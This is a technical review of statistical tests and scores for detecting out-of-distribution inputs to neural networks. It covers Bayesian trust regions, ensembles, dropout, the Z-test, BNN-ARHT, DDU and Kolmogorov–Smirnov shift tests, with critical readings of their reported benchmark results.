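In *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues tested predictions directly to distinguish reliable answers from familiar inputs. They generated outcomes from y = x³ plus noise with a variance of 9. The 2,000 training inputs ranged from −5 to 5, with the middle 30% removed, leaving a gap from about −1.5 to 1.5. The 2,400 test inputs ranged from −6 to 6, so they covered three areas without training data, one in the middle and one at each end.

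They trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units using several methods of approximate Bayesian inference. For each method, they divided the test inputs into regions and tested whether the predicted distributions matched the outcomes there:

1. Train a reference network with a slow but accurate sampling method, and a second network with a faster method.
2. Measure how far apart their predicted distributions are at each test input.
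3. Split the range of inputs where this distance exceeds a threshold, keeping about 200 or more test points in each region, apart from the two ends.
4. Test the calibration of the predictions within each region at the 1% level.

The first of their two tests is a chi-square test on the average squared error, measured relative to the predicted variance:

T = (1/S) · Σₛ (yₛ − μₛ)² / σₛ²

Here S is the number of outcomes in the region, and μₛ and σₛ² are the predicted mean and variance for outcome yₛ. If the predictions are correct and the distributions are normal, T should be close to 1. With 200 outcomes, the test rejects calibration when T is below about 0.76 or above about 1.28. A value that low means the predicted uncertainty is too large, while a value that high means it is too small or the predictions are biased.

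The second is a binomial test, which doesn't assume normal distributions. It counts how many outcomes fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. Out of 200 outcomes, about 190 should, and the test rejects calibration if 180 or fewer do, or 198 or more.

Both tests rejected the predictions at the two ends for all the methods. In the gap, where the networks had seen no data, stochastic variational inference and probabilistic backpropagation still gave calibrated predictions. Two methods based on Kalman filters, which update the weights one observation at a time, failed the chi-square test in part of the gap because their predictions were overconfident or biased.

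Predictions in the gap may have been calibrated simply because x³ is easy to interpolate there. A straight line across the gap differs from x³ by at most 1.3, less than half the noise's standard deviation of 3. At x = 6, by contrast, a line that continues the slope at x = 5 is off by 16, more than five standard deviations. The result in the gap therefore shows that a prediction can be reliable where the input is unfamiliar, as in the linear example, but not that the two methods responded to the lack of training data.

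Both formulas contain the outcome y, which is unknown when a new input arrives, so the tests can't be applied to a new input on its own. They can be used to certify a region in advance, and one can then trust predictions for new inputs that fall inside it. This requires labelled outcomes in every region of interest, including those the training data doesn't cover. That requirement is hard to meet in the OOD problem, since inputs beyond the range of the test data, such as x = 7, belong to no tested region.

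Passing the test also doesn't prove that a region is calibrated. With 200 outcomes, the test would usually miss a predicted variance that is 10% too small. Conversely, testing ten independent regions at the 1% level gives a 9.6% chance of at least one false rejection, even if the predictions are perfect. Walker and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only for one input and one output. With many inputs, dividing the input space into regions that each contain 200 labelled outcomes quickly becomes impractical.

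### Simulated points far outside the data

The results are less favourable for classification than for regression. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, simulated two classes of points in a plane. Both classes are spread evenly in all directions around the origin and differ only in how far from it their points tend to lie. The true probability of each class is known at any location because the formula is known. They trained networks on 250 to 10,000 points and evaluated them on two sets of OOD points, at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 from the origin. In their second dataset, the average distances of the two classes are only 6 and 12.

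They compared six methods:

- an ensemble of 20 ReLU networks
- an ensemble whose members they pushed towards different classes during training
- Monte Carlo dropout with 200 passes
- evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over class probabilities
- a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel
- a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of the inputs as well as the classes

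All six methods gave reasonably calibrated probabilities where training data were plentiful. At the OOD points, with a few noisy exceptions, the four methods based on ReLU networks gave one class a probability close to 1, with a standard deviation close to 0. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. The mixture model was also uncertain, although its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, probably because of numerical errors.

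A test on spread using any of the four ReLU methods would therefore have accepted nearly all the distant points as in-distribution. Changing the number of ensemble members between 5 and 50, or dropout passes between 50 and 500, made no significant difference. This fits the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Each network's probability goes to 0 or 1, and because the same class dominates at the edge of the data in every direction, all the networks predict that class.

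In the second dataset, the networks are also right to choose the more widely scattered class. The distances follow gamma distributions with shape 3 and scales 2 and 4, so that class is about 95% likely at a distance of 20 and almost certain at 100. The networks' confidence in the class is therefore correct, but it doesn't indicate that the input is out of distribution. The Gaussian process identifies the input as unusual, but assigns a probability of only 0.5 to a class that is almost certain.

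The researchers also made a dataset in which the two classes had identical distributions, so that the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. On this dataset, the ensembles and dropout gave OOD probabilities that varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. Evidential deep learning gave 0.5 in some settings, but with a standard deviation close to 0. The Gaussian process also failed, because it estimates the prior variance from the data. As data accumulated without any difference between the classes, this estimate shrank towards zero, and so did the uncertainty. Only the mixture model was uncertain at the OOD points. The Gaussian process's failure supports D'Angelo and Henning's point about the prior, since its kernel had the right shape but its variance was wrong.

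Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, kept the probabilities at around 0.8 instead of 1. The spread of the ensembles then increased with distance on the second dataset when there were at least 1,000 training points, but not on the first. Bounded units remove the cause that Hein and colleagues identified, but they do not themselves make the passes disagree.

Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalizing beyond their three datasets. Their OOD points are also extreme, and they didn't test variational Bayesian networks or the Laplace approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues used. But OOD points should be easy to detect when the problem has only two dimensions and the points lie at sixty times the usual distance.

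### Less disagreement in larger networks

Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share of uncertainty falls in larger image classifiers, so spread may become less useful as networks grow. One likely reason for this fall is that the probabilities from confident networks can't differ much. If every member of an ensemble gives the same class a probability of at least 0.99, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.005. Two members can have quite different logit gaps, such as 5 and 10, but their probabilities are then 0.993 and 0.99995.

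The simulations of Grefsrud and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. Their networks ranged from one hidden layer of 20 units to eight layers of 2,000. Some settings produced high uncertainty at the distant points, but mostly in networks that also classified ordinary points poorly. For dropout, these were mainly the smallest networks. Size and quality of fit changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced the disagreement.

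The second ensemble in the simulation was trained with conflictual loss, a method intended to restore disagreement between members. Fellaji and colleagues introduced it in 2024 after finding that the uncertainty of ensembles, dropout and evidential networks did not reliably fall as training data increased. The method adds fake labels to the training inputs, with a different class for different members, so that the members disagree unless the real data outweigh the fake labels. It made little difference at the distant points. The fake labels apply only to the training inputs, so they have no direct influence on the networks' outputs elsewhere.

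Width alone probably doesn't cause the loss of disagreement. D'Angelo and Henning's infinitely wide Bayesian networks still have uncertainty, and their finite networks came close to the same pattern at moderate widths. The loss seems to have more to do with training several large networks until each is very confident, so it may differ between an ensemble and a properly sampled Bayesian network of the same size.

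The loss matters more for some tests than for others. A conformal p-value uses only the rank of a score, so it stays the same if the spread shrinks by a factor of ten on every input. In the Z-test of Germi and colleagues, the spread is in the denominator. If the average outputs stay the same, a tenfold reduction in spread makes every Z-score ten times larger, and the test, with its critical value fixed at 1.96, accepts many inputs that it would have rejected before.

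## Image benchmarks: tests against confidence scores

Image datasets allow a direct comparison of detectors. Researchers train a network on some images, mix its test images with pictures of something else, and see which score separates the two groups better. It is harder to find the cause of a difference, because a significance test usually comes with a different kind of network, many more passes through the network and a different statistic, any of which could explain a better result.

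Geifman and El-Yaniv found in 2017 that the confidence score, which needs only one pass through the network, did better than Monte Carlo dropout at selective classification, in which a network declines to answer some inputs so as to make fewer mistakes on the rest. Germi and colleagues set out to answer this finding. It doesn't directly show which score is better at recognising OOD images, because a rejected image can be ordinary but difficult. It did, however, make the confidence score the baseline for other methods to outperform.

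### The Z-test with held-out classes

Germi and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, from scratch with the same configuration. One was an ordinary network with the maximum softmax score as its detector, and the other was a Flipout network with the Z-test.

The first dataset came from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Individual objects were cut out and sorted into people, four-wheeled vehicles, four-legged animals and patches of background. The networks trained on 260,000 non-animal crops, and the 40,000 test crops included animals as OOD images. The second dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes. The networks trained on 40,000 images from eight classes, and the other two, cars and trucks, were OOD. Further experiments used test images with blur, added noise, altered brightness (gamma correction)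 or a black patch over part of the object.

| Test images | COCO, Z-test | COCO, softmax | CIFAR-10, Z-test | CIFAR-10, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD classes, no distortion | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Motion blur | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
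| Darkening | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Lightening | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The Z-test has the larger area under the curve in all 18 comparisons, but these areas aren't standard AUROC values because Germi and colleagues counted only the part of each curve where the method could still produce a valid result. The softmax curve stops early because many top probabilities are very close to 1, and the area under the missing part counts as zero.

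This can make a large difference. Suppose the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1 for 70% of the OOD images and 95% of the ordinary ones. No threshold can separate the images within this group, so the curve covers only thresholds at which the detector accepts at least 70% of the OOD images. The area under that part is about 0.29, the same as the softmax result on COCO. The standard treatment of ties connects the end of the curve to the origin with a straight line, which adds about 0.33, for an AUROC of just over 0.62. A coarse set of thresholds would have the same effect as rounding. If the highest threshold tried was 0.99, for example, the curve would leave out everything between 0.99 and 1.

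The areas for the Z-test itself are also puzzlingly low. A standard AUROC of 0.16 would mean that the test ranked images almost backwards, which seems unlikely to result from darkening them. The vertical axis may instead count only images that the method accepts and also classifies correctly. That would explain why Germi and colleagues take the curves' roughly equal starting points as a sign that the two networks classify about equally well. On this reading, a network that classifies 40% of the darkened images correctly can't reach an area above 0.40, however well it detects OOD images. Distortion would then lower the area partly by lowering classification accuracy.

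The most important missing control is still the maximum softmax score on the averaged output of the Flipout network. Averaging alone reduces ties at the top of the scale. If nine passes give "cat" a probability of 1 and a tenth gives it 0.9, the average is 0.99, and the image no longer ties with images that get 1 on every pass. Averaging might therefore close much of the gap between confidence scores and the tests.

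The choice of classes also matters. Leaving out both cars and trucks makes the CIFAR-10 task easier than leaving out only trucks, which a network could mistake for cars. The COCO networks, however, had a background class, and a crop of a sheep in a meadow may look a lot like background. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the areas under the curves would vary if one retrained the networks. The whole system of a Flipout network, repeated passes and a Z-test had a larger area than an ordinary network, but the comparison doesn't show that the test was responsible.

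### The t-test and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues evaluate their t-test on a different task. They call a prediction certain if the difference between the two leading classes is significant at the 5% level, and then check whether certain predictions are correct and uncertain ones wrong. The measure, called PAvPU, is

PAvPU = (correct and certain + wrong and uncertain) / all predictions

PAvPU concerns errors, not OOD inputs. If every output of a network were classed as certain, its PAvPU would equal its accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from PAvPU therefore gives the share of images that are misclassified and flagged as uncertain, minus the share that are correctly classified and flagged. The table shows this difference for some of the reported results, in percent. "Contextual" is the dropout method of Fan and colleagues, which sets the dropout rates separately for each input.

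| Images | Kind of dropout | Accuracy | PAvPU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy MNIST | Standard | 86.36 | 85.63 | −0.73 |
| Noisy MNIST | Contextual | 87.43 | 87.81 | +0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 79.03 | 61.54 | −17.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | Contextual | 80.85 | 81.56 | +0.71 |
| Noisy CIFAR-100 | Standard | 52.01 | 54.25 | +2.24 |
| Noisy CIFAR-100 | Contextual | 53.64 | 58.63 | +4.99 |
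| ImageNet | Gaussian | 69.46 | 72.86 | +3.40 |
| ImageNet | Contextual, trained from scratch | 70.29 | 76.47 | +6.18 |

Differences of less than a point may mean little, since the accuracy may come from one run with average dropout and the PAvPU from many runs with random dropout. But with standard dropout on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test flagged far more correct answers than wrong ones, and always trusting the network would have scored 17 points higher. With contextual dropout, the same test at the same level flagged slightly more wrong answers than correct ones. The test at the 5% level therefore behaved very differently depending on how much the dropout varied the outputs.

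In one experiment, labelled "out of distribution", networks trained on clean digits classified digits with added noise. Contextual dropout had an accuracy of 78.08% and a PAvPU of 78.49%, compared with 75.22% and 74.61% for standard dropout. The experiment measures whether the test flags mistakes after the images have changed. Although the noisy digits come from a changed source, the experiment includes no clean digits to distinguish them from, and a noisy 7 still has a correct answer. The results may not apply to images from an unknown class, especially as Fan and colleagues describe the uncertainty in their method as purely aleatoric.

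These results use the test to compare kinds of dropout, so they provide little evidence about its advantage over a confidence score. The ImageNet comparison includes an ordinary ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 69.75%, but gives no PAvPU for it because a t-test needs more than one output per input. A threshold on that network's top probability would also have divided its predictions into certain and uncertain ones, with far less computation.

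### Trust intervals around trained weights

A better-controlled comparison would start from one trained network and add variation to it. *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection* (Singh and Mishra, 2021) does this by keeping the trained weight values μ and learning how far each weight can safely move from them. Each forward pass draws the weights around μ with standard deviations σ, as in the Bayesian networks of Blundell and colleagues, but the method learns only σ. The trust interval is μ ± 3σ.

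The loss for σ has three parts. The usual classification loss keeps the altered networks accurate, and a penalty on the variance of the class probabilities makes them agree on training images. Alone, these two parts would shrink σ to zero and remove all the variation, so the third part, −log σ, favors wider intervals. The aim is to find weight changes that don't affect predictions on familiar images, in the hope that the same changes will affect predictions on unfamiliar ones.

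Learning σ seems to matter. When Singh and Mishra added noise from a standard normal distribution to every weight of a small MNIST network, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%. Much weaker noise preserved the accuracy, but about 55% of Fashion-MNIST images, which show clothing, passed as digits at the usual FPR95 threshold. With learned intervals, this figure was 12.46%, and the accuracy was almost unchanged.

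To compare the passes, they compute for each class k the mean αₖ and standard deviation βₖ of its probability, and combine them in a measure of agreement:

M = 1 / Σₖ(βₖ²/αₖ) + 1 / (−Σₖ αₖ log αₖ)

The first denominator measures the spread between passes, and the second is the entropy of the average. Dividing by αₖ gives more weight to unlikely classes. If "cat" has an average probability of 0.95 and "dog" has 0.025, the same standard deviation counts 38 times as much for "dog". This helps detect cases where the networks all give "cat" a high probability but differ in which other animals they give almost none.

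M is the sum of two reciprocals, so it is low only when both the spread and the entropy are high. An ambiguous digit that gets (0.5, 0.5) on every pass has no spread, so M is very large and the detector accepts the digit, as an OOD detector should. A car that every pass labels a cat also gets a large M, so the detector accepts it too. The method thresholds M without defining a null hypothesis or computing a p-value, so it is not a significance test, although one could use a calibration set to turn M into a conformal p-value.

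Singh and Mishra compared it with several methods on five networks. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and lower is better. ODIN refines the maximum softmax score by slightly adjusting the input and then dividing the logits by a constant. CMATERDB contains handwritten numerals.

| Network and training data | OOD images | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Ensemble of two | Trust intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
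| Small network, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 27.48 | 27.09 | 36.86 | 12.46 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CMATERDB | 61.48 | 56.80 | 88.32 | 54.80 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 71.35 | 71.39 | 71.46 | 67.41 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | CMATERDB | 58.88 | 59.03 | 44.12 | 48.18 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 70.74 | 71.60 | 82.97 | 64.37 |
| Small network, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 43.80 | 43.18 | 66.12 | 37.00 |
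| Small network, SVHN | CMATERDB | 49.00 | 52.59 | 45.54 | 51.00 |
| Small network, SVHN | Gaussian noise | 19.95 | 19.97 | 60.73 | 1.61 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 70.18 | 69.71 | 69.71 | 68.71 |

Trust intervals outperform the maximum softmax score in eight of nine rows. The gains are large when the OOD images look nothing like the training images, such as clothing against digits or random noise against house numbers (SVHN), and small when the two sets resemble each other. On DenseNet-100, the deepest network, separation of CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 improves by only 1.5 points, and the detector still misses more than two thirds of the OOD images.

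M and the softmax score use the same trained weights, so comparing them is fairer than comparing separately trained networks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement between passes, because M also includes the entropy of the average prediction. Computing that entropy alone from the same passes would show how much the disagreement adds.

The ensemble is a weak baseline here. Singh and Mishra gave it two members so that every method with repeated outputs had the same number, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Equal numbers make sense for comparing computation, but two networks provide only one difference from which to estimate a spread. The ensemble also let through three times as many noise images as the single SVHN network. Averaging two networks should rarely do that much harm, which suggests a problem with how the score used the ensemble's outputs.

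Another reason for caution is the AUPR, the average precision over all thresholds, which Singh and Mishra report as 98.82% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. If the two groups of test images are equally large, an FPR95 of 64.37% limits the AUPR to about 98.0%, even if the ranking is otherwise perfect. The two figures can therefore come from the same ranking only if the groups had different sizes or the two measures treated different groups as positive.

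### BNN-ARHT and its missing baseline

BNN-ARHT compares an image's average features with those of the training set. Chan and colleagues tested it mainly on LeNet, a small early image network with about 62,000 parameters. They trained the network on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets) as OOD images. The main comparison covers seven competing methods, including dropout and an ensemble of five, but not a plain softmax score.

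On MNIST, there is almost no room for improvement. BNN-ARHT had AUROCs of 99.51% on Fashion-MNIST, 99.98% on Omniglot and 99.97% on SVHN, while dropout had 99.33%, 99.85% and 99.96%. The results on CIFAR-10 say more:

| OOD images | Dropout | Ensemble of five | BNN-ARHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.23 | 71.25 | 77.78 |
| Omniglot | 77.15 | 86.77 | 92.77 |
| SVHN | 78.09 | 76.15 | 82.01 |

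The lead on Fashion-MNIST is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 5 points for both BNN-ARHT and dropout. The other two leads are larger, but when Chan and colleagues repeat the SVHN task with the same network design in a second comparison, dropout gets 68.58% and the ensemble 61.01%, while BNN-ARHT stays at 82.01%. If the competitors' results can move by 10 or 15 points, a lead of 4 points over dropout isn't reliable. At least one competitor, evidential deep learning, also failed to train properly. It classified only 21% of MNIST digits correctly, so its poor detection results don't reflect the method.

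A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 and SVHN compares several scores, including the plain softmax score. It is the most informative part of the study because it separates the effect of the network from the effect of the score. The values are AUROCs in percent.

| Score | Ordinary LeNet | Bayesian LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 77.50 | 81.30 |
| Entropy | 80.22 | 82.49 |
| RHT, the statistic before standardisation | 79.06 | 82.29 |
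| ARHT | 79.07 | 82.64 |

Most of the improvement over a plain softmax score comes from using a Bayesian network, and very little comes from the high-dimensional test, ARHT. Switching from an ordinary network to a Bayesian one improves the result of the maximum softmax score by 3.8 points. On the Bayesian network, using ARHT instead of entropy adds only 0.15 points, and on the ordinary network ARHT is more than a point worse than entropy.

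The AUPR values suggest the opposite, with 91.69% for ARHT and 78.14% for entropy on the Bayesian network. But RHT has an AUPR of only 64.07%, when it should be close to ARHT's. ARHT is RHT standardised by subtracting and dividing by quantities that barely differ between images, so the two statistics should rank the images in nearly the same order. The calculation probably treated OOD images as positive for some scores and in-distribution images as positive for others. SVHN's standard test set has 26,032 images and CIFAR-10's has 10,000, so switching which group is positive would change the AUPR a great deal. AUROC is the safer measure here because it doesn't depend on which group is larger.

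Chan and colleagues also tried larger networks on this task. With ResNet-18, BNN-ARHT reached 88.16%, compared with 82.19% for the best competitor. They made only two of the network's layers Bayesian, because the variance grew too much with depth when all of them were. They didn't report a softmax score with this result, so it isn't clear whether ARHT's contribution, which was small on LeNet, is greater on a larger network.

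### Bayesian scores from small training sets

Raina and Schmah compared scores for ordinary and Bayesian networks when training data are scarce, which is when a distribution over the weights should help most. They trained LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They also took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each test they mixed 5,000 in-distribution images with 5,000 from one of four OOD datasets.

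The Bayesian networks made 500 passes for each image. Entropy uses the average class probabilities. The other scores use the average logits:

- The maximum logit works like the maximum softmax score but skips the softmax function, which can hide differences between images.
- The nearest-neighbor score is the distance from an image's logits to those of the k-th nearest training image.
- The class-based version adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes, so it also penalises images that lie between several classes.

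The table shows the average AUROC over four OOD datasets, in percent.

| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images: ordinary | Bayesian | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images: ordinary | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 73.26 | 91.78 | 90.47 | 91.21 |
| Mutual information | – | 90.39 | – | 68.66 |
| Maximum logit | 50.43 | 93.52 | 90.69 | 92.58 |
| Nearest neighbor | 85.37 | 86.51 | 81.80 | 81.25 |
| Class-based nearest neighbor | 87.01 | 93.83 | 90.28 | 90.88 |

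The Bayesian version does better in every comparison except the simple nearest-neighbor score on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the best score uses logits and beats entropy and mutual information. The simple nearest-neighbor distance also uses logits but does worse than entropy.

With 500 training digits, the Bayesian network was also a much better classifier, which could explain some of its advantage. Accuracy probably explains little of it with 5,000 digits, when the Bayesian network classified 97.9% correctly and the ordinary one 97.0%. Entropy still averaged 95.6% AUROC with the Bayesian network and 79.4% with the ordinary one. The AUROC gap was 39 points with 500 training images, 19 with 1,000 and 16 with 5,000.

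The ordinary networks' results varied erratically with the amount of training data. With 500 training digits, entropy had an AUROC of 14.5% on Omniglot, so the network was usually more confident about foreign characters than about digits. The AUROC was 85.8% with 1,000 digits and 71.7% with 5,000. Chance in training, which Mukhoti and colleagues also found to matter, is a more plausible cause of these swings than the added data. A single ordinary network may therefore score unusually low by chance. The variation that Raina and Schmah report is across OOD datasets, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

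Two further controls would help explain the Bayesian network's advantage. Running the network once, with every weight at its mean, would show how much of the advantage comes from its training and how much from the 500 passes. An ensemble of five ordinary networks would show whether averaging over a few independent training runs is enough. If either did nearly as well, most of the passes would be unnecessary.

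The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, ranging from −0.6 to +1.9 points. Pretraining may be the reason, because a network already trained on more than a million photographs benefits less from a prior over its weights. This is only a guess, since the images and the network also differ from those in the MNIST experiment. Pretraining also makes "OOD" less clear. A picture of a beach differs from the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but the network's pretraining data, ImageNet, may include many beaches.

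### Averaging and disagreement

Raina and Schmah's results also allow a comparison on the same network between mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes, and entropy, which depends only on the passes' average.

| Bayesian network | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 500 digits | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| LeNet-5, 1,000 digits | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| LeNet-5, 5,000 digits | 95.6 | 95.3 |
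| ResNet-18, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 91.2 | 68.7 |

Disagreement detects OOD inputs about as well as the average on MNIST but far worse on CIFAR-10, where it does little better than chance on two of the four OOD datasets. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a simple normal distribution for CIFAR-10 and a more flexible mixture for MNIST. That would fit D'Angelo and Henning's argument that the prior determines whether passes disagree on unfamiliar inputs. But the CIFAR-10 network was also larger and pretrained, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prior's effect.

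Together with the small difference between ARHT and entropy, these results suggest that repeated passes help mainly by producing a better average. This would count against the Z-test, which divides by the spread. On the CIFAR-10 network, where the spread carries so little information, dividing by it might even make the average less useful. Nobody has shown this for the Z-test itself, which might combine the average and the spread more successfully than mutual information does. Anyone with the trained networks could check this in an afternoon, since all the scores come from the same stored outputs.

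The standard datasets may also hide an advantage of measuring disagreement, which is meant to distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, because their creators selected clear examples. Wrongly flagging every ambiguous image therefore barely lowers a detector's score on these datasets.

### One pass and a density

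Mukhoti and colleagues built the Dirty-MNIST dataset to expose this problem. It combines ordinary digits with artificial ones that have several plausible labels. They used Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, as the OOD data. An ordinary network's softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be, but for clothing it varied widely and overlapped with both.

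Their solution, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses one ordinary network and a single pass:

1. Train a classifier with constraints on how much its layers can stretch or compress distances.
2. Compute the features of every training image, and fit a normal distribution to the features of each class.
3. For a new image, add up the densities of these distributions at its features, weighted by how common each class is.
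4. If the density is low, treat the image as OOD. If it is high, use the softmax entropy to see whether the image is ambiguous.

The constraints in the first step address feature collapse, in which a network gives an OOD image nearly the same features as a familiar one, so that no statistic computed from those features can separate the two. DDU uses spectral normalisation to cap how much a layer can amplify differences between inputs, and residual connections, which pass a layer's input on alongside its output, to limit how much it can shrink them. On Dirty-MNIST, the density separated digits from clothing with a constrained ResNet-18, but not with LeNet or VGG-16. BNN-ARHT reached 99.5% on ordinary MNIST with features from a Bayesian LeNet, so it would be interesting to test it on Dirty-MNIST's ambiguous digits.

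Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU performs about as well as deep ensembles on several pairs of datasets, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN and ImageNet against ImageNet-O. The ImageNet pair is a much larger problem than any in the comparisons of significance tests. DDU also outperformed two more complicated single-pass methods. If these results hold up, repeated passes aren't necessary for detecting OOD images or for separating them from ambiguous ones. DDU does require constraints on how the network is trained, so it doesn't help someone who receives a network trained without them.

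Feature collapse points to a more basic objection to detectors built on classifiers. A pet classifier can confidently label a car a cat because its confidence score measures how strongly it favors one class over the others, not whether the input resembles its training data. Testing features instead doesn't fully avoid the problem, since training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its classes. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs by their ears and muzzles without representing wheels, and all its random variants may ignore wheels too. If they do, neither more passes nor a better test can recover the missing information.

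The objection shows only that such detectors can fail. AUROCs are above 90% for many pairs of datasets, so classifiers often pick up relevant differences without being trained to. Broad pretraining should help, because a network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object needs features for wheels as well as muzzles. For someone who only wants to know whether to trust the classifier's answer, the margin between classes is also at least part of what matters. The objection is strongest when the OOD images share the features that the classifier uses, and the FPR95 values of around 70% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 may be an example.

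### Deliberately altered images

The studies differ on whether a detector should flag a noisy or otherwise altered picture of a familiar object. Fan and colleagues count a flag as correct only if the network misclassifies the noisy image, and Germi and colleagues seem to do much the same. Singh and Mishra count a flag on any altered image as correct, even if the network still recognizes the object. A detector that does well by one of these standards could do badly by another.

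Singh and Mishra added two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images and plotted the agreement measure M for the clean and noisy versions. M was lower for the noisy images, most clearly with DenseNet-100. They also altered images with a standard attack designed to make networks misclassify them, and the M values for clean and altered images moved further apart as the attack became stronger. The results are histograms without detection rates, so it's hard to say how many altered images a detector would catch at a reasonable false alarm rate. Strong alterations are also the easiest to notice by other means. Success against a fixed attack doesn't show that a detector would work against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

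### Computing cost

The methods differ enormously in the number of passes for one image.

| Method | Passes per image in the experiments | Additional storage |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 1 | None |
| DDU | 1 | A mean and covariance matrix for each class |
| Trust intervals | 2 | A second number for each weight |
| Deep ensemble | 2 to 5 | A full network for each extra member |
| t-test with dropout on MNIST | 20 | None for standard dropout |
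| BNN-ARHT | 300 | A second number for each Bayesian weight, and the mean and covariance of the training features |
| Bayesian scores of Raina and Schmah | 500 | A second number for each weight |

The Z-test is missing because Germi and colleagues don't give their number of passes.

The Bayesian scores need 500 times as many passes as the ordinary ones but take only roughly 4 to 15 times as long, because hardware can process many passes in parallel. Raina and Schmah measured 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for the Bayesian scores and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the ordinary ones. Their networks were small, though, and a large network can keep the hardware busy with a single pass, so its running time would be much closer to proportional to the number of passes.

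Many of the passes may be unnecessary. Chan and colleagues found that BNN-ARHT worked about as well with 5 passes as with 300, and Singh and Mishra saw little change in their measure between 2 and 10 passes. If averaging is the main benefit, this is expected, because an average stabilizes after a few passes. This reasoning doesn't apply to a Z-test or t-test with a fixed critical value.

A fair comparison would also give the confidence score the same amount of computation. Instead of making 300 passes through LeNet, one could run a much larger network once. In Chan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, PostNet, which needs only one pass, improved from 76.0% with LeNet to 82.2% with ResNet-18. That is about level with BNN-ARHT on LeNet, and the larger network would probably classify the ordinary images better too.

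## Experiments on groups of inputs

A detector that examines one input at a time has very little evidence. If the members of an ensemble disagree about an image, the image may be OOD, but they also disagree about some familiar images. It is easier to judge a hundred new inputs from one source together, by checking whether the ensemble disagrees about them more often than usual.

Suppose the members disagree about 5% of in-distribution inputs, and about 12 of 100 new ones. The null hypothesis is that the new inputs come from the training source, so each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disagreement. The number of disagreements X then follows a binomial distribution, and

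P(X ≥ 12) = Σₖ C(100, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.004

where k runs from 12 to 100. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis for 10 or more disagreements, which gives a false alarm rate of 2.8%. If the new source really has a disagreement rate of 12%, this test detects the shift 77% of the time. Flagging each input that causes a disagreement would catch only 12% of the new inputs, with a false alarm rate of 5%. A group of 20 is a modest improvement, because the test then needs at least four disagreements and detects the shift 21% of the time.

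The calculation treats the 5% as known. Fisher's exact test allows for uncertainty in both rates, and gives a p-value of 0.007 if the 5% comes from 50 disagreements among 1,000 calibration inputs, or 0.063 if it comes from 5 among 100. The inputs also have to be independent, so a hundred frames from one video of a dog count as far fewer than a hundred observations.

A group can be unusual even if every input in it is ordinary. For example, if a pet classifier suddenly receives only cats, each photograph is ordinary but the mix of animals has changed. Testing a group may also detect out-of-distribution inputs that a confidence score misses. If the classifier confidently labels a car as a cat, the output looks like the output for a real cat. But a hundred such cars would produce a hundred "cat" answers in a row, which would be extremely unlikely if half of the usual photographs show dogs.

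### Comparing softmax outputs between groups

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways to detect a change of source. The best overall uses the softmax outputs of one ordinary network:

1. Run the network once on each held-out in-distribution image and each new image.
2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where K is the number of classes.

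The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. For one class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

D = maxᵥ |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|

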